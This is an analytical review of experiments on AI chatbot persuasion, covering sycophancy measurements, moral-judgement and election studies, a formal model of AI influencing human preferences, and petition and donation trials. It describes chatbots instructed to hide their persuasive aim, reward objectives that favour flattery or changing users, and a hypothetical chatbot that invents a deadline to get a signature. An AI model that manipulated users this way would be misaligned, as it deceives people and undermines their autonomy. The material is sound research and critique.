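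An ideal reasoner would not be certain in advance that a chatbot never flatters. The naive listener is certain of this, and because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, she will go on trusting the chatbot however often it agrees with her. An impartial chatbot would support her stated opinion at most 60 per cent of the time, and the chance of it doing so 20 times in a row is less than 1 in 27,000. To notice such a pattern, she would have to keep track of what she said, what the chatbot replied, and what it might have replied instead. People with limited memory and attention often fail to do this, and in predictable ways. Acemoglu and colleagues add that a fully Bayesian customer could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, which would stop the platform from profiting from its knowledge.

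Whether a misled listener is uninformed or boundedly rational seems to depend on what she has had a chance to notice. A listener misled by a chatbot's first message may simply be uninformed. But if the chatbot has agreed with her a hundred times and she still thinks it impartial, she has failed to use evidence she had, which fits the usual meaning of bounded rationality.

A gap between a credence and its benchmark does not prove manipulation. Someone who trusts an honest weather forecaster too much also has a gap, though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. A speaker can also steer a listener without creating a gap. In an example by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so she would convict nobody without further evidence. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates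 all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, correctly gives each incriminated defendant a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60.

### What an experiment would have to measure

To estimate how far a chatbot has misled someone, a researcher needs four things:

- the prior, which is her credence before the message;
- the perceived likelihoods, or how probable she thinks the message would be if the claim were true and if it were false;
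- the speaker's true policy, which determines how probable the message really was in each case;
- the posterior, which is her credence afterwards.

With all four, the researcher can divide the gap into two parts. Suppose the woman in the first example had reported 0.8 after hearing the chatbot. Her own assumptions implied 0.7, and the chatbot's true policy implied 0.5:

0.8 − 0.5 = (0.8 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.2.

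She made an error of 0.1 in reasoning from her assumptions, and her mistaken beliefs about the chatbot added another 0.2. These two errors can also cancel out. If she had stayed at 0.5, she would have matched the benchmark even though she trusted the chatbot too much and updated too little.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, carried out part of this calculation for language models. They asked each model for its prior, the two likelihoods and its posterior, then compared that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives. For example, if a model reports a prior of 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2, its posterior should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12) = 0.67, so an answer of 0.80 is an error of 0.13. The questions concerned how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. When the researchers asked for probabilities directly, without mentioning anyone's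 opinion, typical errors ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B.

Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion to the question and attributed it either to a named third person or to the user. All six models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. The extra movement was equivalent to going from 50 to 65 per cent in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but only from 50 to 52 per cent in GPT-4o mini. Agreeing with the user generally increased the error of answers that had already moved too far and reduced the error of answers that had not moved far enough. They do not count the reduction in error as better reasoning, because the model gets closer to the right answer for the wrong reason.

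The Bayesian answer that Atwell and colleagues use to measure error accounts for the original evidence but gives no weight to the added opinion, although they accept that a rational agent should treat that opinion as evidence. More importantly for manipulation, the benchmark uses the model's own likelihoods. By this standard, Chandra and colleagues' naive listener would have an error of zero even if she were 99 per cent confident in a falsehood, because her conclusion follows exactly from her assumptions. Detecting her mistake requires knowing the speaker's true policy.

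Experiments on people that collect all four quantities are hard to find.

| Study | Prior | Perceived likelihoods | Speaker's true policy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atwell and colleagues (language models) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Rating of the first rule | No | Set by the researchers | Rating of the last rule, which may differ |
| Kovach and colleagues | Yes | Half the participants knew the assistant's accuracy | Accuracy known | Yes |

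Batista and Griffiths came close, and could have asked participants how they thought the AI chose its sequences. For the congestion charge, a researcher could ask, "If the charge would not cut traffic, how likely is it that this chatbot would tell you it would?" The question may make people suspicious, so the researcher should ask only a randomly chosen half of them before the conversation. Their answers could then be used to estimate the group's average assumptions, but not any one person's.

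A chatbot's policy is easier to study than a human persuader's, because researchers can run the same system thousands of times. Suppose they test it on claims with known answers, using simulated users who hope each claim is true, and it endorses 90 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones. An endorsement should then multiply a listener's odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises a probability of 0.50 to only 0.53. This calculation treats every endorsement as the same message. A real reply has hundreds of words, and the probability of its exact wording is of little use, so researchers would have to decide which features count as evidence. They would also need claims whose truth they can check, unlike the claim that the charge would be "good for this city".

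## Moral judgements and candidate preferences

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to show that someone's credence is too high for her evidence, but not that she judges an unfair manager too harshly or likes a candidate too much. They can still measure whether a chatbot changed her judgement and whether the change lasted. To call the change harmful, they also have to decide whether the person as she was before the conversation or as she was after it should evaluate the change.

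### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight scenes, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely) and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes again.

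The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was 5, it picked a side at random. Its instructions described it as neutral and prohibited it from revealing which side it was arguing for.

To combine the two directions, Teng and colleagues calculated a persuasion index:

index when the chatbot argues for strictness = (later rating − first rating) / first rating

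index when the chatbot argues for leniency = (first rating − later rating) / first rating

A positive value means the rating moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing. The control condition had no such direction, so the researchers always used the first formula there.

| | Persuasive conversation | Unrelated conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the conversation | 0.087 | −0.020 | 0.107 |
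| Two weeks later | 0.158 | 0.030 | 0.128 |

The difference in the index between the persuasive and control conditions barely changed from the end of the conversation to the follow-up, although Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even grew stronger. The index nearly doubled after persuasive conversations, but it also rose in the control condition. The reported test results imply a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.17 for the difference at the end of the conversation and 0.00 to 0.25 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues found no significant change in the ratings themselves between those two times.

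The index also depends heavily on where a person starts. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 scores 1/2 = 0.5, while someone who moves from 8 to 7 scores 1/8 = 0.125, although both have moved one step towards the chatbot's position. The average therefore depends on both how far people move and how many start low.

Regression to the mean is a problem here as it was in PersuasionTrace, because this chatbot also argued against the side on which people had started. Suppose that it has no effect, and that chance alone moves half the ratings from 3 to 3.5 and the other half from 7 to 6.5. In the persuasive condition both changes count as successes, and the index is

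(0.5/3 + 0.5/7) / 2 = 0.12.

In the control condition they partly cancel out:

(0.5/3 − 0.5/7) / 2 = 0.05.

The difference of 0.07 would look like persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by comparing persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversation, only the persuaded ratings had changed, so regression probably does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, control ratings that had started above 5 fell, while the persuaded ones stayed level. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups also narrowed, as it would if the control ratings were catching up. To settle this, they would need to compare each group's total change from the first rating to the follow-up.

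They also excluded two participants from the index because their values were more than two standard deviations from the average. In a bell curve, about one value in twenty is that far out by chance, and someone whose moral views a chatbot had greatly changed would be an outlier too. The result at two weeks was barely significant (p = 0.043) with 45 people, so including the other two could change the conclusion.

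The ratings are easier to interpret than the index. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The initial fall of half a point is about 6 per cent of the scale, and neither average crossed the midpoint.

Teng and colleagues call these changes in "core moral values", but that is less clear. They chose scenes that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, mostly without much confidence, so that ratings could move either way. They also suggested in the chatbot's instructions that it raise matters such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant who imagines that the manager had nobody else to promote may judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. Judgements of punishment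 also changed less consistently. The effect on the punishment index was modest at first, and two weeks later the index did not differ detectably from the control condition.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But neither question was about the chatbot's purpose, and people can find a chatbot convincing while knowing that it is trying to influence them.

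### Candidates and a ballot measure

A rating that runs from one candidate to another is closer to a preference than most ratings in these experiments, because it compares two options. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used such ratings before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). They also had people rate a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

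| Vote | What 0 and 100 mean | People in the analysis | Comparison | Difference in later ratings (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Harris, Trump | 2,306 | Pro-Trump AI and pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian election | Carney, Poilievre | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre AI and pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish president | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki AI and pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
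| Ballot measure, strong opponents | No, yes | 99 | Persuasive AI and control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Ballot measure, people between the extremes | No, yes | 193 | AI arguing for yes and AI arguing for no | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | No, yes | 209 | Persuasive AI and control group | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

Most of these figures compare two AIs that argued for opposite sides, so they are not persuasive effects as we have used the term. The American difference of 2.9 points could mean that each AI moved voters about 1.5 points toward its own side, or that one moved them the full 2.9 points and the other had no effect.

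American preferences were also very stable. A model based mainly on people's first ratings explained 94 per cent of the variation in their later ones, compared with about 79 per cent in Canada and Poland. The ballot measure on psychedelics produced the largest differences, perhaps because few people had thought much about the subject.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the pro-Harris AI raised Harris's share by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump AI, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 2.2. The corresponding effects in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points. Stated voting intentions therefore changed along with the ratings, although they are also self-reports.

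Voters' preferences depend partly on beliefs about what the candidates have done and would do, even though no fact settles who should win an election. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the difference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on claims that someone could check.

Lin and colleagues' supplement also compares ratings before and after the conversation within a single group, which can mislead. In Canada, Carney supporters who were less than 100 per cent likely to vote became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Carney AI, while those who started at 100 became 1.2 points less likely. Regression to the mean alone could produce both changes. On average, Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney AI ended up only 0.5 points more likely to vote than those who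 talked to the opposing AI (plausible range −1.7 to 2.7), though there was weak evidence of a larger gap among those who had been less sure of voting.

### Did the effect on voters last?

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent responded. To estimate how much of the effect remained, they fitted the equation

change at follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × first rating,

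where both changes are measured from the first rating. For candidate preference, b was 0.34, and they conclude that about a third of the effect persisted. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their first rating, b would be 0.25.

But b can be positive even if nobody changes their mind. If a woman's first rating happens to be too low, both of her later ratings will tend to be higher, so her immediate and delayed changes will agree. Suppose that people's real preferences have a standard deviation of 20 and never change, and that each rating adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction of the third rating gives equal weight to the first two, and

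b = 20² / (20² + 20² + 10²) = 0.44.

Including the first rating in the equation does not prevent this. Lin and colleagues checked their method with simulations, but the first two ratings in those simulations had no random error.

A direct comparison between the two groups avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26 per cent of the original difference in candidate preference remained. This was about 0.75 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining difference in stated votes was 3.0 percentage points for Harris and almost zero for Trump. The effect on candidate preference may have lasted, as a small part of the effect on British policy attitudes did, but the experiment was too small to show it.

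### A model in which the AI can change the person

Suppose a chatbot permanently changes which candidate a voter prefers. The change was a mistake by her old preference but an improvement by her new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a model for such cases.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the AI tries to get the highest total score. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI's actions can change θ as well as s.

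Suppose a voter supports candidate A, and each week her AI assistant can either send her speeches by candidate B or do nothing. While she supports A, she gives a week of speeches a value of −10. A week of speeches makes her support B, and she then gives such a week a value of +10. A week without speeches makes her support A again, and she gives it a value of 0 whichever candidate she supports. The total value over three weeks depends on which of her preferences are used to judge it.

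| Who judges | Speeches every week | No speeches |
|---|---|---|
| The voter as she was at the start | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | 0 |
| The voter as she is each week | −10 + 10 + 10 = +10 | 0 |
| The voter as she is at the end | +10 + 10 + 10 = +30 | 0 |

Her old self condemns the speeches and her new self approves of them. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

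Many people will side with the old self here, because the assistant seems to be indoctrinating her. But the same numbers could apply to a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and many people would side with his new self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

They do define influence itself. An AI influences someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. By this definition, the piano lessons are influence too.

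### Eight objectives for the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give the AI. The third column shows what an AI pursuing each one would do with our voter, who initially supports A.

| Objective | Who judges | With the voter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Sends speeches | Rewards making her easier to please |
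| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Sends speeches | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Does nothing | Can lock in her first views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Does nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how she develops | Does nothing | May rule out nearly every action |
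| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Misses later costs, and a longer plan may do better |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | Does nothing | Any one version can veto an action |

Engagement-maximising recommenders pursue something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this objective will always favour changing a person if the AI plans far enough ahead. Suppose a supporter of A gets at most 1 point a week from the assistant, a supporter of B gets 2, and someone switching from A to B gets −10 in the week she switches. Over n weeks, changing her gives −10 + 2(n − 1) points and leaving her alone gives at most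 n, so changing her gives the higher total from the thirteenth week.

Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but creates others. An AI that optimizes only for the next click will offer misleading headlines, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Final reward gives the AI even more freedom, since it can ignore any complaint the person will eventually stop making. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so training may reward flattery or hiding information if either wins them over.

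Initial reward can fail when the person starts in a bad state. If our voter had supported B when the AI learned her preferences, it would have sent her speeches every week and brought her back to B whenever she wavered. The objective can also lead the AI to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because only his original ambition counts. Natural shifts reward, which resembles the safe shifts for recommender systems, also fails in this case.

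Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits an action plan only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. It then chooses a permitted plan for which no other permitted plan is better for one version without being worse for another. ParetoUD would rule out the speeches, but also the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or make value judgements about which influence is acceptable.

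### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose letting people judge whether a change in their own preferences was welcome. They argue that causal analysis can show that a system changed someone's taste, but only her meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, can show whether the change was welcome. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them.

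People also have preferences about how they change. A voter may be happy to be persuaded by accurate evidence but object to being secretly steered. Suppose a participant in Teng and colleagues' study wanted to become more forgiving, but would have refused to talk to a chatbot that concealed its aim. She would welcome the direction in which her rating changed but reject the method. Her rating would be the same if she had welcomed both or neither.

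Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could get a user's consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. They concede that this may not end manipulation, because a system could first change someone's meta-preferences and then follow the new ones, though they leave open how easy that would be.

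Measuring meta-preferences also brings back the problem of which self should judge. Researchers could ask the voter whether she minds coming to support B either before the conversation, when her old self would answer, or afterwards, when her new self would. Asking in advance may also create a meta-preference, because most people have probably never considered whether they want to judge nepotism less harshly.

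Ashton and Franklin's partial answer is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. Researchers could test this by asking about general meta-preferences in a separate survey weeks before an experiment, and again afterwards in both the persuasion and control groups. If the answers stayed the same in both groups while the ratings of candidates moved, the answers would provide a more independent standard for judging the shift. Carroll and colleagues' model would also have to be extended to use meta-preferences, because its reward functions score what the AI does and what happens in the world, but do not directly score a move from one cognitive state to another.

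### Which part of θ a stance scale captures

People use a stance scale to report how strongly they favour a candidate or condemn an act. Each answer is one evaluation that a person's cognitive state produces, and many different states could produce the same answer.

Carroll and colleagues chose the term "cognitive state" over "preferences" partly because current methods for learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. A stance scale mixes them too, so a change in the rating does not show which of them changed.

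Another problem is that a stance scale records the person's evaluation of a candidate or a manager, while the eight objectives require her evaluation of what the AI did. Teng and colleagues came closer by asking participants how much they liked the chatbot, but they asked only after the conversation, when the chatbot might already have changed the standards participants used to judge it.

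## Petitions and donations: when attitudes do not predict action

Researchers often measure attitudes because they expect attitudes to guide action. *Artificial Influence* (2023) relayed the view that persuasion is most dangerous when it changes attitudes, since these are closer than opinions to what people actually do. Yet most experiments measure only ratings or stated intentions. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote, but Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quoted David Rand, a senior author, cautioning that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

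In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues measured attitudes and actions in the same people. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults across two experiments. The AI changed both attitudes and actions, but the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures.

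### Signing with a real name

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions that real organisations were running, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, talked with an AI for about seven minutes, and gave both ratings again. They could then sign the petition, but to do so they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

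About a fifth of participants were in the control group and talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The AI had instructions to get everyone else to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The table shows how much more this second group did than the control group.

| Action | Study 1 (September 2025) | Study 2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
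| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the organisation and not to an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks on a repetitive task that earned the organisation 3p each, up to 100 | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The easier actions changed most. Extra donations came to about 8p per person, and the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

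In Study 2, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standardised units, or 15 per cent of the standard deviation of people's first ratings. If that standard deviation was 1.5 steps on the seven-point scale, the average rating rose by less than a quarter of a step, which is about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The effects on signing (19.7 percentage points) and on support (0.15 standardised units) are not directly comparable because they are in different units. We can compare them if we assume that people's inclination to sign follows a bell curve, and that a person signs if her inclination passes a threshold. To add 19.7 percentage points of signatures, the AI would then have to raise everyone's inclination by at least half a standard deviation, whatever share would have signed anyway. On these assumptions, the effect on signing was more than three times as large as the effect on support.

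Some of that effect may have little to do with persuasive skill. The control group talked about something else, while the persuaded participants had both heard a case for the petition and just spent seven minutes discussing it. No group discussed the petition with an AI that wasn't trying to get them to sign, so the study doesn't show how many signatures came from attention alone.

### Support and signing across conditions

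Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a condition's effect on attitudes predicted its effect on action. Study 1 had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and Study 2 compared eight strategies. The researchers estimated each condition's effect on support and on signing, then correlated the two effects across conditions. The correlation was 0.05 in Study 1 and 0.18 in Study 2, and neither differed significantly from zero.

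With so few conditions, these correlations are very imprecise. The usual approximation transforms a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n conditions. For r = 0.05 and n = 15, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a plausible range of −0.47 to 0.55. For r = 0.18 and n = 8, the range is −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the studies narrows it to between −0.37 and 0.51. The experiments therefore rule out a near-perfect match between the two effects, but leave room for a moderate positive relationship, or a negative one.

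Random error also pulls correlations towards zero. Each condition in Study 1 had roughly 430 people, so chance alone would make the measured effects on signing vary by about 2 percentage points. If chance accounted for half of the variation between conditions, even a perfect relationship between the true effects would produce a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. In Study 2, the strategies' effects on signing differed slightly more than chance would explain.

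| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
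| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on her values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence for the cause | +16.2 |

The weakest strategy's effect on petition signing was more than two-thirds as large as the strongest's. By contrast, the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standardised units, and some were not detectable. When all strategies produce similar numbers of signatures, there is little variation for attitudes to predict.

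### Facts change ratings more than signatures

The evidence about how the AI persuaded people is stronger than the two correlations. Participants rated how much new information they learned from the conversation. In Study 1, conditions in which people reported learning more also had larger effects on support (r = 0.87), but not on signing (r = −0.15). The same approximation gives plausible ranges of 0.65 to 0.96 for support and −0.61 to 0.39 for signing. These ranges don't overlap, so 15 conditions are enough to show that reported learning correlates more strongly with effects on support than with effects on signing. Study 2 produced almost the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16.

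Learning and support are both self-reports, though, and a pleasant conversation might raise both. The randomised instructions avoid this problem. In Study 1, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Signing rose by 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In Study 2, the same information strategy was among the best for support and the worst for signing.

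Even the worst result was 16.2 percentage points, so facts do move people to act, but they have no advantage over other methods. Their advantage for attitudes is not entirely settled either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145, and their results contrast with earlier findings that information prompts boost persuasion.

In some long-standing psychological theories, a person's actions can change without a change in attitude. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Behavior Change* describes one of these, the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do something depends on her attitude towards doing it, her sense of what others expect, and her belief that she can do it successfully. A chatbot that helps her find five minutes to sign a petition could affect that last belief without changing her opinion of the cause.

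That theory also concerns a different kind of attitude from the one in the petition experiments. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) distinguishes an attitude towards an object, such as cars, from an attitude towards an action, such as driving to work. Someone may strongly support electoral reform and still think signing petitions is pointless. In the research Albarracin summarises, efforts to change knowledge, beliefs and general attitudes had the smallest effects on behaviour, while making an action easier was among the most effective approaches. Participants' ratings of how worthwhile signing the petition was might therefore have predicted signatures better than their ratings of support.

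### Conditions are not people

A person's attitude may still affect what she does even when the correlation between attitudes and actions across conditions is near zero. Suppose half of a control group supports a petition, and 60 per cent of supporters and 20 per cent of everyone else sign it. One chatbot wins new supporters, while another wins hardly any but makes signing easier for people who already agree.

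| | Share who support | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | All who sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Chatbot that wins support | 60% | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Chatbot that makes signing easier | 51% | 70% | 20% | 45.5% |

The second chatbot has a tenth of the first one's effect on support but a larger effect on signing. In every row, supporters are at least three times as likely as others to sign, yet comparing the two chatbots would suggest that attitudes are irrelevant to action. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and Albarracin warns of it in her own aggregated data.

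Studies that compare individuals do find a connection. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* found medium-to-large correlations between behaviour and both intentions and experiential attitudes, which concern how pleasant or unpleasant an action seems. The connection weakens along the way from attitude to action. For drinking, *Combining motivational and volitional approaches to reducing excessive alcohol consumption in pre-drinkers* cites correlations of 0.62 between attitudes and intentions and 0.54 between intentions and behaviour. If attitudes affected drinking only through intentions, their correlation with behaviour would be

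0.62 × 0.54 = 0.33,

and attitudes would account for 0.33², or about 11 per cent, of the variation in how much people drink.

Many of these studies also rely on people to report their own behaviour. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* found a correlation of 0.31 between attitudes and self-reported energy saving. For observed energy saving, the correlation was 0.34, but the plausible range was −0.10 to 0.67.

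None of this shows what happens to a person's behavior when her attitude changes. People who care about the environment may save energy for other reasons, such as having thrifty parents. The petition experiments don't show it either, because each participant rated her attitude twice but had only one chance to sign, so we can measure the change in her attitude but not in her willingness to sign.

### Supporters who had not yet acted

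Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and effects on action among people who had. Study 1 counted people as prior supporters if they had given the petition a 6 or 7 out of 7. The researchers offer this pattern as an explanation for the weak link across conditions. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuasion, which wins people over, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

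A ceiling on the ratings could explain why supporters' ratings rose less, because supporters who start at 6 or 7 have little or no room to rise, but it could not explain why signatures rose more among supporters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report a robustness check indicating that ceilings do not explain the difference. But no analysis of the ratings can detect when someone who answers 7 both times cares more about the petition the second time.

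The other half of the pattern could arise even if the AI affects supporters and non-supporters equally. Suppose again that people sign once their inclination passes a threshold, and that 40 per cent of supporters and 5 per cent of non-supporters would sign without the AI. If the AI raises everyone's inclination by half a standard deviation, the shares become about 60 and 13 per cent. Signing rises by 20 percentage points among supporters and by 8 among non-supporters because more supporters were close to the threshold.

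On either explanation, the people whose behaviour changes most are those whose ratings can hardly change. Costello and colleagues found the opposite in the conspiracy experiments, where arguments for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the posts people wrote and were willing to share.

### Donations to Save the Children

The last of the experiments comparing AI with debaters and other skilled persuaders measured donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A control group had a text conversation about a non-political topic. All participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

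| Persuader | Participants | Extra share of the £1 donated, compared with the control group | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 percentage points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 percentage points | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Compared with the control conversation, Claude therefore raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

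The difference of 14.7 percentage points between the effects of AI and the canvassers (plausible range 11.3 to 18.1) is more certain than the claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective. Both effects were measured against a control group of only 341 people, so an error in that group's result would shift both in the same direction, which would change their ratio but not their difference. If the difference is fixed at 14.7 and the canvassers' effect varies across its plausible range, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.

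This result also narrows the earlier finding about facts. Information about an issue was the weakest strategy for petitions, but information about what a donation would achieve worked well here. The latter is about the action itself, which fits Albarracin's distinction. But the experiment did not compare Claude's strategy with others, so it cannot show that the choice of facts made the difference. Because its main outcome was the donation rather than a change in attitude, the experiment is a second case of AI changing what people do, but it does not retest whether attitudes and actions change separately.

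About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, though the charity had already received the first donations. Attitude researchers can treat an effect that disappears within months as small, but a payment or signature remains even after the person is no longer inclined to give it.

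The stakes were low, and participants were paid to take part in the conversation. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that outside paid studies, the difficult part is getting someone's attention. This limits how many people a chatbot can influence, though less so if they already consult it every day.

### What two measures of manipulation would miss

Suppose a woman rates the congestion charge at 85 but has never acted on that view. One chatbot reminds her, accurately, that a petition for the charge closes on Friday, and helps her choose a time to sign. Another invents a deadline and a shortfall, telling her that the council votes tonight and that the petition is ten names short. She signs in both cases and still rates the charge at 85.

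| | Accurate reminder | Invented deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 0 points | 0 points |
| Does signing fit her baseline of 85? | Yes | Yes |
| Would she have signed without the chatbot? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Has she acquired a false belief? | No | Yes, about the vote and the missing names |

A definition based on belief shift misses the second chatbot because her view of the charge has not changed. A conversational version of the Manipulation Score misses it too. That score looks for actions that go against the baseline, and by that measure the chatbot has helped her act on her own preference.

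A control group would show that such chatbots increase signing, but the accurate chatbot also increases it. As with ratings, the comparison would not show which individuals the chatbots had influenced.

To tell the two chatbots apart, a researcher would have to ask the woman about the action as well as the cause: when she thinks the vote is, how many names are missing and what one more would achieve. Her answers would reveal a faulty mental state, which is one of the three alternative causes in Kenton and colleagues' definition. They would not settle cases like commitment escalation, which need not involve a false belief. A woman who has told a chatbot three times that she cares about clean air may sign because refusing would now be embarrassing. People could dispute whether that embarrassment is a penalty the chatbot has imposed, and so counts as pressure. She may also have meant to sign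 for months and be glad something finally made her do it, but neither her rating nor her signature would show this.
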